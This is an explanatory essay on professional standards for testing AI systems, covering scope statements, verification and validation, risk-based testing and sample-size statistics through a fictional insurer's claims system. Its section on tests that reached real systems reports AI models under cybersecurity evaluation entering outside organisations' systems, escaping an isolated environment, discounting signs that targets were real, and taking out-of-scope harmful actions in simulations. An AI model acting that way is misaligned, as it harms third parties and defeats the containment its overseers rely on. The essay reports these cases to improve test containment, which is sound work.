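# Professional Standards for Testing AI Systems: Scope, Records and Independent Review

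## What is a professional standard for testing AI, and who writes one?

A professional standard for testing artificial intelligence (AI) is a rule about how members of a profession test an AI product. They must follow it or explain why they did not, and those who do neither can be disciplined or lose their status. Actuaries (who price and manage insurance and pension risks), accountants, software testers, security testers, regulators and international standards bodies all now have documents on the subject. Only a few of these documents are professional standards in the strict sense. Many offer advice, some are voluntary technical specifications, some are exam syllabuses, and some are law. They share much of their vocabulary, including the word "should", so they are easy to confuse.

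### Models, systems and two kinds of check

An AI model is the component that turns inputs into outputs. Today it is usually a trained neural network, a mathematical function with many numerical values that a computer has adjusted to fit data. An AI system is the whole product built around one or more models, including data feeds, software, settings, safeguards and human steps. For example, an insurer might use a model to score claims for signs of fraud. The system also includes the feed that supplies claim details, the cut-off score above which the software holds back payment, and the claims handler who decides what to do next. Even if the model's scores are accurate, the system can delay honest claims because somebody set the cut-off too low.

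The boundary between an AI model and an AI system is not fully settled. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, describes a model as a core component of a system. The International Actuarial Association's *Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2025) adopts that wording and adds that an AI model differs from a traditional one by having adaptive and autonomous features. Taken literally, this addition would exclude the insurer's fraud model if its developer had frozen it after training and a person made every decision. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and counted 83 definitions of AI system and related terms against 43 of AI model. Many of the definitions of AI model described it only by its place in a system. The paper proposes treating the trained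 settings and the network's architecture as the model, and other components, such as the interface that handles inputs and outputs, as part of the system.

Liability can depend on where that line falls. In a Chinese case discussed by Sun and colleagues, the court convicted the developers of the AlienChat application of producing obscene material. It held them at fault, rather than the developer of the underlying model, because system-level components had elicited the obscene output.

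A further complication is that actuaries were using the word "model" long before neural networks became common. The Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 56*, the US profession's standard on modelling, defines a model as having an input component, a processing component and a results component that turns the output into useful business information. That definition includes some of what an engineer would call the system, so an actuary who reports having tested "the model" may have tested more than a machine-learning engineer who reports the same.

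Verification and validation are different checks, although people often use the words interchangeably. In ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* (2025), verification means confirming with objective evidence that a product meets its specified requirements, and validation means confirming that it meets the requirements of a specific intended use. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government measurement agency, gives an example of each in its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025). A software supplier seeks verification that the AI system it built matches the client's specification, while an organisation buying a system validates that the system meets its business needs. The insurer's fraud-flagging system could pass the first check and fail the second if the specification did not match what the insurer needed.

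Validation depends on knowing how a system will be used. NIST points out that a model's developer is unlikely to know how resellers and end users will use it, while end users know their own requirements but lack the developer's technical insight. Machine-learning engineers also use the term "validation data" for the examples with which they compare candidate models during development, which is different from validating a finished product for its use. The definitions are still not settled. In August 2026, NIST was again inviting comments on how to define testing, evaluation, verification and validation, alongside its draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026).

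### Why AI strains ordinary software testing

In the simplest kind of software test, a tester chooses an input, writes down the output the specification calls for, runs the program and checks whether the actual output matches. This method works well when the same input always gives the same output, somebody can state the right output in advance, and the program changes only when a programmer edits it, but AI systems can violate all three conditions.

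An AI system's outputs may vary between runs. A language model, for instance, usually picks each word partly by chance, so it can answer identical requests differently, and passing a test once proves little. If a system gives an unacceptable answer once in every fifty runs on average, it has a 98% chance of passing a single run and about an 82% chance of passing ten independent runs in a row. NIST therefore warns that evaluators will often have to rely on probabilistic findings, which need more careful interpretation than a plain pass or fail. Actuaries have long worked with stochastic models, which have chance built into them, and the International Actuarial Association's *Testing of Artificial Intelligence Models or Systems* (2025) suggests that they could apply their existing standards for testing such models to AI.

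When testing AI, there is often no single correct answer to check against. Software testers call the source they use to determine the correct output a "test oracle", and *ISTQB® Certified Tester*, from the exam provider iSQI, lists the lack of clear oracles among the ways AI testing differs from traditional testing. A payroll program has an oracle because an accountant can work out the correct deduction. A program that summarises medical letters has many acceptable outputs for each letter, and many unacceptable ones that read just as smoothly. The tester therefore needs criteria for judging the summaries, and people or software to apply them. NIST cautions that some objectives cannot be made precise enough to test.

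Behaviour also depends on context. A system that performs well in an evaluation may perform differently when people use it in ways the evaluators did not try. A model's role can also change how it should be tested. The International Actuarial Association observes that a model which informs a human underwriter (the person who decides whether to insure someone, and at what price) will probably need a different standard of testing from one that makes the decision alone. Engineers usually manage complexity by testing small parts separately and then testing how they fit together. This is harder with a large model, because its behaviour is hard to predict, which makes it hard to reason about its effect on the parts that engineers build on top of it.

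Finally, the system under test may change. Some models continue to learn from new data after release. Others stay fixed but become less accurate because the data they now receive no longer resemble the data they were trained on. Specialists call this drift. A test result for an AI system is therefore evidence about one version at one time, and may no longer apply to the current product.

The International Actuarial Association warns that conventional software testing methods may be insufficient for AI. ISO/IEC build their document on an existing series of software testing standards, whose concepts they consider applicable to any AI system, and add further kinds of test for data and models. The two positions are compatible. Planning a test, running it in an orderly way and reporting the result are as useful for AI as for payroll software, but passing the test is weaker evidence that somebody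 can rely on an AI product.

### The documents and their authors

Professional associations mostly write guidance, which is advice that carries no penalty of its own. The International Actuarial Association's testing paper is an example. Accountancy bodies, such as the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales, also publish guidance for their members, but can discipline them under their own codes.

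Regulators also issue guidance, which can be hard to classify. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, through which US state insurance regulators coordinate their work, has a bulletin on insurers' use of AI that is neither a model law nor a regulation, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*. The bulletin is meant to guide insurers in complying with existing laws, and some states have gone further and written their own rules. Guidance can be influential even without legal force. Many financial firms, including insurers, have adopted or adapted the guidance on model risk that the US Federal Reserve issued for banks in 2011, as the International Actuarial Association notes.

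Professional standards in the strict sense are written by standard setters and backed by disciplinary action. In the United States, the Actuarial Standards Board writes Actuarial Standards of Practice, including No. 56 on modelling. In the United Kingdom, the Financial Reporting Council sets standards for auditors and actuaries and can bring disciplinary cases.

Technical standards have different authors. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish documents negotiated by committees of experts from many countries. Their AI testing document is a Technical Specification, a type of document ISO uses for work still under technical development or for subjects on which immediate agreement on a full International Standard is not possible. ISO publishes such specifications for immediate use and to collect feedback. The word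 "shall" in these documents marks a requirement for anyone who wants to claim conformity. No one has to make that claim unless a contract, a regulator or a law requires it.

Certification is a formal statement that a person, firm or product has met an organization's criteria. The International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB) certifies individuals. Candidates for its certificate in AI testing have an hour to answer 40 multiple-choice questions and need 65% to pass, according to ISTQB's *CT-AI Version 2.0*. The certificate is evidence of a tester's knowledge, but not of how well they tested any particular system. CREST, a membership body for the security industry, accredits firms that test computer systems by attacking them and also examines individual testers.

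Law binds everyone it covers, whatever their profession, and the state enforces it. The European Union's AI Act, for example, distinguishes between the providers and the deployers (roughly, the suppliers and the organisational users) of AI products. As Sun and colleagues explain, it also assigns different obligations to providers of models and providers of systems. The boundary between models and systems is unsettled, which makes it hard in practice for people to work out which duties are theirs.

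Specialist evaluators, who write some of these standards, have no long-established profession behind them. Organisations such as the non-profit METR and the UK government's AI Security Institute test the most capable ("frontier") models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. They largely use methods they developed themselves, and often depend on a model's developer for access to it.

### The same word with different force

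The two actuarial bodies show how much guidance can differ from a standard. The International Actuarial Association's testing paper of November 2025 opens with a disclaimer that the paper is not an international standard of actuarial practice, "nor does it set standards or requirements". The disclaimer overrides any wording in the paper that might suggest otherwise. So the paper's statement that actuaries should check test data for bias is a recommendation, and an actuary who ignores it breaks none of the Association's rules.

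"Should" has a different meaning in an Actuarial Standard of Practice. The Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 1* (2013), which governs how to read all the others, uses "must" for a step to which the Board expects no reasonable alternative and "should" for what is normally the appropriate practice. Failing to follow either is a deviation, but an actuary who makes the disclosures the standard calls for does not breach it. An actuary who deviates without disclosing it breaches the profession's code of conduct and becomes subject to its counselling and discipline process. "Should consider" is a lighter duty, and an actuary who genuinely considers the step and judges it inappropriate has complied.

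Under Standard No. 56, an American actuary who builds a model to price car insurance should test it enough to ensure that it reasonably represents what it is meant to represent, if people will rely on its output in a way that matters. An actuary who skips this testing should disclose that, and may be disciplined for not doing so. The international paper covers AI in much more detail, including particular measures of fairness, but for this actuary it is part of what the Actuarial Standards Board calls other actuarial literature, which members may choose to consult.

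Binding standards have limits. The US standards bind only members of the US actuarial organisations, so a data scientist outside those organisations could build the same pricing model as an actuary without having to follow them. The standards are also deliberately general and leave much to professional judgement, including how much testing is "sufficient". Writing them can take years. The Board released its first draft of Standard No. 56 for comment in June 2013, went through three more drafts, and adopted the final text in December 2019, nearly three years before ChatGPT appeared. The International Actuarial Association took about twenty months to go from its statement of intent on AI to three published papers. The Actuarial Standards Board's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists a revision of Standard No. 1 among its projects, but no standard specifically on AI. For now, American actuaries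 must follow the general rules on models, but the advice they have on AI specifically is not binding.

Advice can later become binding, so it matters whether it is precise enough for somebody to comply with. The International Actuarial Association, for example, publishes model standards that become binding only where a national standard setter adopts them. NIST similarly plans to submit its draft on AI testing to the committees that write ISO/IEC standards, and expects to have no more say after that than any other typical contributor.

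Much of the precision in a professional standard concerns ordinary matters, such as what the testers tested, what they wrote down, and who checked their work. An insurer that announces "we have tested our claims system" may have tried one model on last year's data, kept no results, and relied on the word of the team that built it. An outsider would have to ask about all three matters to judge the announcement.

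## What should be fixed before testing begins?

Before testing begins, the testers should agree on a test scope, a written statement of which version of the system they will examine, for what use, what result they would treat as a failure, and what they will leave out. A team that has already seen the results may choose criteria that its system happens to meet, perhaps without noticing.

Suppose an insurer's AI system reads the files for 40,000 home insurance claims a year and recommends whether to pay each claim, refer it to a specialist or reject it. A claims handler has to confirm every rejection, but recommended payments go out without anyone looking at them. The insurer and its figures are fictional, but the decisions it faces in planning a test are ordinary.

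### Purpose, version and components

The International Actuarial Association advises actuaries to define the AI system's goals and the criteria for success first. Its testing paper lists nine factors that shape a test's objectives: the system's purpose, its operator, the end user of its results, the quality of the data it needs, its complexity, its level of risk, its impact on customers, knowledge of AI models, and the company's IT environment. The objectives should also satisfy seven principles: fairness, explainability, accountability, transparency, functionality, robustness and trust.

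The nine factors make a reasonable checklist, although the Association does not explain how to weigh them against each other. The principles are harder to use. Testers can derive tests fairly directly from functionality, which the Association divides into performance, security, usability and compatibility, but they cannot do the same for trust until somebody specifies whose trust matters and how to measure it. The paper suggests metrics for accuracy, fairness, explainability and robustness, but none for accountability or trust.

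For the claims system, the intended purpose is to recommend a decision on a home insurance claim. Writing this down also shows which uses the test will not support. A good result on claims decisions would not be evidence that the insurer can later use the recommendations safely to decide which customers should pay more at renewal. The scope should also name the people involved. Claims handlers use the recommendations, while customers never see the system but bear most of the harm from its mistakes.

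The scope then needs to identify the exact version and configuration. For the claims system, this means the model, the written instructions that the insurer gives it, the software that reads scanned documents, and any cut-off scores. If the insurer rents its model from a supplier, the supplier may replace the model while everything on the insurer's side stays the same. (When such a change calls for a new test is a separate question.)

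Configuration can change what a test result means. The UK's AI Security Institute said it disabled some safeguards during its cybersecurity tests to assess the models' maximum capability (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Meta says its AI model hacked another company*). This was sensible for that purpose, but the results describe the models without those safeguards, not the products the public can use. A reader who does not know the configuration could easily mistake them for results about the public products.

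Next, the testers decide which components to include. The International Actuarial Association recommends testing the data, the models, the environment in which the system will run, and the system as a whole. It states that its own paper focuses on models, and nearly all of the paper's detailed measures concern them, although short passages cover whether data flow correctly between components and whether users can understand the output. An actuary who followed only the detailed measures would test less than the Association recommends.

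NIST's *Outline* (2025) of a future standard on AI testing gives the example of an organisation that wants to know whether its AI system is secure but examines only the model. Even if it tests the model very well, its findings do not reflect the security of the system, because they leave out the infrastructure around the model.

### Harms, test cases and pass criteria

A list of possible harms helps testers choose cases. The claims system could reject or delay a valid claim, pay an invalid one, make more mistakes for some groups of customers than for others, or reveal personal data. The International Actuarial Association recommends test cases that could show whether the system's failures disproportionately affect particular people or groups. It also points out that a system can disadvantage a group without direct information about who belongs to it. Postcode and occupation, for instance,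 can stand in for characteristics the insurer has withheld from the model.

The test cases should resemble the claims that the system will receive in use. Testers also need boundary cases, at the edge of what the system can handle, because the training data may have included few examples like them. For a home insurer, these might include an exceptionally large claim, a policy that began the day before the loss, or a file with missing pages. The Association adds that AI models may be inherently unsuited to such cases, and that testing should show where their limits are. The claims system can refer a claim instead of deciding it, which is the correct response to many boundary cases. In those cases, a confident approval or denial should count as an error.

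The Association places pass criteria at the same early stage as test cases, and elsewhere suggests setting thresholds for acceptable error rates across different groups. It understandably proposes no particular thresholds, because actuarial work varies so much, but someone has to choose them. Suppose the insurer's team hopes for 90% correct rejections and the test shows 87%. If the team wrote down its 90% target beforehand, the system has failed, and the team must either improve it or justify an exception. Without a written target, the team may decide that 85% was always reasonable. The team also needs enough cases to rely on a figure such as 87%, and how many it needs depends on how rare the errors are.

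A test environment is the machines, data and connections that testers use. The Association wants it to be controlled, consistent and secure, and to protect personal data. It also warns that testing an AI system may require a lot of computing power. It is better for a team to discover this during planning than partway through testing.

Every scope leaves something out because, as NIST observes, the number of combinations of components and situations that an organisation might want to evaluate grows explosively with complexity, while its time and money do not. The scope should therefore list what will not be tested and give a reason for each exclusion. Leaving out business claims creates the same gap in the evidence whether the organisation does not use the system for them or ran out of time to test them, but a reader should worry only in the second case. Under NIST's outline, evaluators would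 tell readers what they could and could not measure, and why they gave one objective priority over another. The International Actuarial Association's advice on setting objectives does not mention exclusions, which is surprising because actuaries are so used to stating the limits of their work.

That advice also does not cover who may change the scope once testing has started. Some changes are legitimate. For example, testers who discover that the system uses a data feed nobody told them about should add it to the scope. Other changes remove a group of cases after the system has done badly on them. To tell these apart later, a reader needs to know who approved the change, why, and whether that person had seen any results. The person who approves changes should not have a bonus or deadline that depends on the system passing.

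### Choosing tests according to risk

The ISO/IEC technical specification on testing AI gives testers a method for deciding where to focus their effort. They start from the risks associated with an AI system and with its development and maintenance, and use those risks to select suitable practices, approaches and techniques.

The specification builds on the software testing series ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119. (IEEE is an engineers' professional association.) According to ISO/IEC, Part 1 of that series introduces the concepts. Part 2 sets out test processes at three levels: the policies of the whole organisation, the management of a testing effort, and the running of the tests. Part 3 covers test documents and includes templates, and Part 4 describes techniques for designing test cases. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 20246, covers reviewing documents and other work products without running the software.

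The AI specification explains how to apply these to AI systems, and an annex gives an example risk assessment. The specification also makes the older standards on test processes and test documents normative, meaning that at least some of their content counts as a requirement of the AI specification. An insurer that wanted to claim conformity would therefore need those older standards as well.

In risk-based testing, testers estimate how likely each failure is and how much damage it would do, then test the worst combinations first and most thoroughly. The insurer might decide that misreading a scanned repair bill is likely and moderately harmful, and therefore test the document reader on poor scans. Wrongly rejecting a claim may be less common but can leave a family unable to repair its home, so this failure needs a larger test that includes the handlers. A badly aligned heading on the handler's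 screen may need only a quick look.

The International Actuarial Association similarly advises that the depth of testing should reflect risk, complexity and materiality (how much depends on the output). It names claims processing and payment among the uses where rigorous testing matters more.

This approach is attractive to an organisation with limited money, but it depends heavily on the first step. A risk that nobody lists will not be tested, and a team under pressure can rate an inconvenient risk as low. Recording each rating with the name of the person who made it at least allows somebody else to challenge it.

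### The standards still in draft

ISO/IEC plan several companion parts, but the ones AI developers may find most useful are not finished. Part 3 covers verification and validation analysis, including simulation and formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a system has a certain property. Its final text reached the formal approval stage on 6 February 2026, according to ISO/IEC's project record. Part 7 will give guidance on red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. ISO/IEC registered it in April 2025, and it is still at an early stage. Part 8 will cover systems that generate text replies to text prompts. A working group has prepared a draft, which ISO/IEC describe as building on Part 7.

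If the insurer's system uses a language model to read claims, its testers can buy an overview of AI testing from this series, but the series does not yet include a finished specification for red teaming or for judging generated text.

NIST's proposed standard on AI testing, evaluation, verification and validation is further behind. NIST accepted comments on an outline until September 2025. At the end of July 2026, the testing standard was still only an outline, although a parallel draft on public documentation was already a full text. INCITS/AI, the US committee, would have to propose the testing standard to ISO/IEC as a new project.

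Even a finished version would leave most decisions to the insurer. NIST intends to provide a general framework because it thinks the field is developing too quickly for specific technical rules. The framework could help the insurer turn a vague objective into something testable, but the insurer would still have to decide how many wrongful rejections are too many.

NIST has published other, more practical drafts, all of which are voluntary. Its TEVV-Athlon framework is a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own objectives. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, released in January 2026, covers tests that run a language model through a fixed set of tasks and score it automatically. Its first group of practices covers defining the objective and then selecting the benchmark. The objective should come first so that testers don't pick a well-known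 benchmark and work out afterwards what the score might mean.

### A scope statement for the claims system

Nothing in the unfinished documents prevents the insurer from writing a usable scope now. A short version could look like this.

| Item | What the insurer writes |
|---|---|
| Purpose and users | The system recommends pay, refer or reject on home insurance claims. Claims handlers use the recommendations, and customers bear the results. |
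| Version | Release 4.1, with the model, its instructions, the document reader and the cut-off scores frozen on 1 March. |
| Components | The claim-file feed, document reader, model, cut-off rules and handler's screen, plus the handler's decision on each recommended rejection. |
| Harms | Rejecting or delaying valid claims, paying invalid ones, making more errors for some groups, and revealing personal data. |
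| Test cases | Past claims that two experienced handlers have decided afresh without seeing the recommendation; boundary cases; and recommended rejections that the testers know to be wrong, mixed into the handlers' normal queue. |
| Pass criteria for wrongful rejection | At least nine in ten recommended rejections are correct. Handlers overturn at least eight in ten of the wrong ones. After their decisions, no more than one claim in 1,000 ends in a wrongful rejection. |
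| Environment | A copy of the live system that cannot send payments or letters. Handlers work at their usual speed with their usual caseload. |
| Exclusions | Business claims, because the insurer does not put them through the system. Deliberate attacks, because a security firm tests for those separately. |
| Changes | Only the head of risk may approve a change, in writing, with a reason and a note of whether anyone has seen results. |

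The table gives pass criteria only for wrongful rejection, and the insurer would need to set others for delay, invalid payments, unequal treatment and privacy. But the criteria for wrongful rejection are enough to show why the scope should include the handler.

Suppose the system recommends rejecting 2,000 of the year's 40,000 claims, and 1,800 of those recommendations are correct. The model has met its target of nine in ten. The other 200 claims are valid, and whether they are paid depends on the handlers. If the handlers spot 160 of the 200 errors, 40 claims are wrongly rejected. This is one claim in 1,000, so the system just passes. If the handlers accept every recommendation, all 200 are wrongly rejected, which is five times the limit. The model's recommendations are the same in both cases, so testing the model alone would not show whether the system passes.

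Counting how often an insurer's handlers agree with the system becomes a less reliable way to detect careless review as the model improves. In this example, the careful handlers confirm 1,840 of 2,000 rejections, or 92%, while the careless ones confirm 100%. If 99% of the model's recommended rejections were correct, a careful handler would confirm about 99% of them, which is almost the same rate as a colleague who never opened the file. The scope therefore includes rejections that the testers already know to be wrong, so that the test measures whether handlers catch errors even when errors are rare.

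Handlers who know that they are taking part in such a test may read more carefully than usual. The insurer can reduce this problem by telling staff that it runs these checks from time to time, without saying when. The test could also harm customers. If the copy of the system turns out to be able to send letters, a real customer could receive a rejection that the testers invented.

### Permission and containment

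Security testers have long managed this kind of risk, because they attack computer systems with the owner's consent. Before they start, they agree rules of engagement with the client. These typically specify which systems the testers may attack, which actions are off limits, when the work will take place, what to do with any confidential data they find, whom to call if something breaks, and when to stop. Unauthorised access to a computer is a crime in many countries, so a test may be an offence without written permission. That permission must come from somebody entitled to give it. A company cannot authorise an attack on its supplier's servers just because its own software connects to them.

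Rules of engagement set out what a tester is authorised to do, but they do not physically prevent the tester from going further. That requires containment, meaning technical barriers such as a network with no route to the outside. With human testers, clients have often relied heavily on the rules. A professional who realises they have reached the wrong company's server has strong legal and career reasons to stop, and accreditation by a body such as CREST gives clients some assurance of competence. An AI agent is a model that takes a series of actions on a computer with little human involvement. It has no professional licence to lose, and it may be able to act for hours before anyone checks on it.

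### Tests that reached real systems

In 2026 several AI developers disclosed that models under cybersecurity test had entered the systems of outside organisations. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reviewed 141,006 test runs in July and found three such incidents. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), each model was trying to retrieve hidden information from a fictional target. The instructions stated that the models were in a simulation and had no internet access, but the machines did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company whose test environment it was using. Neither company knew until the review. The earliest incident dated from April, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed anything.

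In September Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which added a fourth incident, from January. It also involved an exercise by the same partner, false information about internet access, and a connection that should not have existed. The four incidents consisted of seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. The companies had left a gap in the scope as well as in the environment, because in all four incidents the instructions did not specify which systems were in scope or where the model could look for the hidden information.

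Meta disclosed a similar case in August, in which a model entered a third party's service during testing by Irregular. Meta attributed it to a misconfiguration that inadvertently gave the model internet access, Ortutay reported. Google also confirmed that its models had entered real companies' systems during tests, *The Indian Express* reported in September.

In at least the Anthropic and Meta cases, the basic failure was that nobody checked whether the environment matched the scope. The plan called for an isolated environment, and the people involved believed they had one. Anthropic has acknowledged that carefully checking every route to the internet before the tests, and monitoring the tests as they ran, would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

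Checking for an unintended connection would not have prevented every incident that came to light that summer. OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated environment through a previously unknown flaw, so a check of the settings might well have found nothing wrong. The UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given models internet access, but some of them went beyond what it had sanctioned and engaged in potentially harmful activity directed at real people and organisations. The institute contained this activity within about an hour of discovering it. The scope for testing an AI agent therefore has to cover permitted actions as well as permitted connections, and somebody has to enforce both.

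Anthropic has changed its mind about how much of the blame lies with the environment. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, since the models had reason to believe that everything they encountered was simulated. By September it had concluded that the models were also at fault, because they had tended to discount evidence that the systems were real and had been willing to risk harm to finish a task. But it still believed that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

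Anthropic's follow-up experiments suggest that clear limits help but are not enough. When researchers reran parts of the incident involving Claude Opus 4.7 and added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. The company also built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the stated scope. In that exercise, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, and two newer models in roughly 30%. Anthropic is cautious about what these simulated results imply for real settings, but they cast doubt on its suggestion in July that clear instructions about scope would probably have kept the models off the internet. I would not want to rely on written limits alone.

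Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes new terms that the company set for outside testers at the end of August. By default, a cybersecurity test must run in an isolated environment whose only outside connection is to the model, and the testers should verify this before every evaluation. They should also confirm that the exercise has a solution, because a model that cannot complete its task inside the environment is more likely to look outside it. Every prompt should state the targets, the permitted actions and the limits of the network. During the test, a monitor given the same scope should alert a human and end the exercise if the model exceeds that scope.

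One of these terms concerns wording. Anthropic now wants testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if somebody has configured the network wrongly. When the claim that the models had no access was false, it gave them a reason to treat real systems as part of the simulation.

These terms resemble rules of engagement but add a duty to check that the barriers work. They are more precise than the International Actuarial Association's advice on test environments, which calls for control and security but not for anyone to confirm them. However, they are one company's conditions for organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. Anthropic can enforce them because it controls access to those models, but no professional body backs them.

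The insurer can apply the main idea with little effort. Before the first test, a named person tries to send a letter and a small payment from the copied system to a dummy account. If either arrives, the environment does not match the scope and testing is postponed.

### Leaving room for surprises

Some testers may object that a fixed scope keeps them from finding problems that nobody imagined when setting it. The 2026 incidents support this objection. Anthropic admits that its testing before release did not anticipate them, and that it had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its scope. Its first search for incidents also missed a set of transcripts. The company found the fourth incident only after it came across those transcripts while assembling material for METR, the outside evaluator. It then widened the search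 to about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar or greater severity.

It is better to keep the scope, which protects the insurer against choosing criteria after the fact, and reserve part of the testing time for exploration. In exploratory testing, people decide what to try next based on what they have just seen, instead of following a script. ISO/IEC note that the test processes in the 29119 series support both scripted and unscripted testing, so a team can do this within the standard. Hugging Face (2025), a company that hosts AI models and datasets, told NIST that AI evaluation extends beyond testing, evaluation, verification and validation, and listed exploratory testing among its examples.

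The insurer's scope might give three experienced handlers two days to look for claims that the system gets badly wrong. It would specify the version, the environment and the notes the handlers must keep, but let them choose the claims. One of them might notice that the system tends to reject claims when the customer's letter and the repair bill give different dates, a risk nobody had thought to list.

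The insurer can draw only limited conclusions from those two days. NIST's outline defines testing as a strictly specified and repeatable procedure. A handler following a hunch does not meet that definition, although the work may still count as evaluation in NIST's broader sense. If the handlers find a serious fault, the insurer has good reason to delay the release. If they find nothing, it has learned much less, since another three handlers might have looked elsewhere, and it should not count the two days towards the pass criteria. The insurer should turn any fault they find into a repeatable test case and add it to the scope, with the date and the reason.

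The objection also doesn't apply to containment. Testers don't need to touch other people's systems to explore freely, and the less predictable the testing is, the more the insurer needs to know that its letters and payments cannot be sent outside the company.

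## How much testing is enough to support a claim?

Documents that call for "sufficient" testing rarely specify how much that is. The International Actuarial Association wants testing of AI models to be sufficient in both coverage and rigour, but gives no number of cases. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a best-practice document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, produced by government evaluators in nine countries and the European Union. It explains that the number of cases affects what testers can detect and advises them to weigh thoroughness against cost, but it doesn't set a minimum either.

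Three hundred test cases may be plenty or far too few, depending on what the organisation wants to claim. Someone has to state the claim, the error rate that would make it unacceptable, and how confident a reader should be in the result. Those three decisions determine how many cases are needed.

### How many clean cases the insurer needs

Suppose the insurer from the previous section draws 300 past claims at random, runs them through its system and its handlers, and finds no wrongful rejections. If the true rate of wrongful rejection is *p*, and the cases are independent, the chance of a clean result in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The insurer can work out the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

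(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

If the true rate of wrongful rejections were higher than 1%, a run of 300 cases without one would happen less than one time in twenty. Statisticians call 1% the 95% upper confidence limit. When a test finds no errors, this limit is approximately three divided by the number of cases. At a rate of 1%, the insurer would wrongly reject 400 of the year's 40,000 claims. Its scope statement allows one in 1,000, or 40.

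To support a limit of 0.1%, the insurer needs about 2,995 cases without an error. A test of 300 claims could miss an error rate above that limit. In the earlier example, handlers who accepted every recommendation let through 200 wrongful rejections a year, a rate of 0.5%. A system with those handlers would have about a 22% chance of handling 300 claims without an error.

Allowing no errors can also make a good system likely to fail. A system that wrongly rejects only one claim in 2,000, half the permitted rate, would fail the 2,995-case test more than three times out of four. The insurer can make the test fairer by allowing a few errors and using more cases. If it allows one error, it needs about 4,740 cases to support the same limit, and if it allows two, it needs about 6,290. It should choose among these plans before testing, because a team that keeps adding cases after an error until the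 system passes is no longer running the test it planned.

The insurer can save a lot of work by sampling only the claims the system recommends rejecting. These make up about 5% of claims and, leaving aside claims the system refers to a specialist, are the only ones that can end in a wrongful rejection. A random sample of 2,995 claims would contain about 150 of them, and the other 2,845 could not reveal a wrongful rejection. The insurer's limit of 40 wrongful rejections a year is 2% of its 2,000 recommended rejections, and 149 cases with no wrongful rejections, drawn from those 2,000, are enough to support it. Two experienced handlers have to decide each test case afresh, so this takes 298 decisions instead of 5,990. This works only if the system keeps recommending rejection at about the same rate, which the insurer can easily check.

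Software testers have more precise advice than actuaries on this point. *Certified Tester AI Testing Syllabus* (Dussa-Zieger, Reid and colleagues, 2026), on which ISTQB's AI testing certificate is based, works through two examples. In the first, a safety-critical system must be shown with 95% confidence to be 99% reliable. By the formula above, that takes 299 test cases, all of which must pass.

Their second example asks for 98% accuracy with a margin of error of four percentage points either way, again at 95% confidence. It takes 601 cases, because the calculation assumes the least favourable true accuracy, 50%, at which results vary most by chance:

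*n* = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.04² ≈ 600.25, rounded up to 601.

At least 589 of the 601 must pass. If exactly 589 do, the margin shrinks to about 1.1 points, so true accuracy could still be roughly 97%. That result supports the claim that accuracy is close to 98%, but a customer who needs at least 98% should ask for a higher score. A four-point margin would be useless to the insurer, whose limit is only a tenth of a point.

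The syllabus also describes sequential testing, in which testers analyse results as they arrive and stop once the evidence is strong enough. In the second example, they might stop after about 170 cases. This is legitimate if the plan includes the stopping rule, but a team that stops whenever the figures look good will overstate its system's accuracy.

### Why running a case again does not make a new case

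Running the same test claim again adds nothing if the system treats that claim the same way every time. A team that gets 300 clean results by running 30 claims ten times each still has only 30 clean cases, and its upper limit is about 9.5%, or 3,800 claims a year.

In practice, an AI system's answers to the same claim usually vary somewhat, so repeats carry some information. Survey statisticians estimate how much with a simple formula. For *N* results from *m* runs per case, where ρ is the correlation between runs of the same case,

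effective number of cases = *N* ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ].

If a team runs each claim ten times and gets 300 results, a correlation of 1 between runs of the same claim leaves 30 effective cases, and a correlation of 0.5 leaves about 55. The team would have 300 effective cases only if the runs were completely uncorrelated. The same problem arises with claims that resemble each other, such as fifty from a single storm.

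The International Actuarial Association suggests over-sampling, which means increasing the share of a rare group in the test data. Testers learn more about the group if they find more claims from it, but not if they copy the claims they already have, as over-sampling often involves. Either way, the test data no longer have the same mix as real claims, so testers must reweight the results before they quote an overall error rate, a step the Association does not mention.

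Repeated runs can also reveal differences in consistency that an average score hides. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026, separates variation between questions from variation between runs of the same question. The models NIST examined averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning tasks. On word problems about simple tables of data, they were fairly consistent on each question but did better on some questions than others. They were less consistent on each question when asked whether arguments were logically valid.

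NIST also distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates for the wider population are more uncertain, because the testers might have happened to pick easier or harder questions. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark without good evidence that they differ on similar tasks elsewhere. The insurer wants to know about next year's claims, so it needs the estimate for the wider population, with its wider confidence interval.

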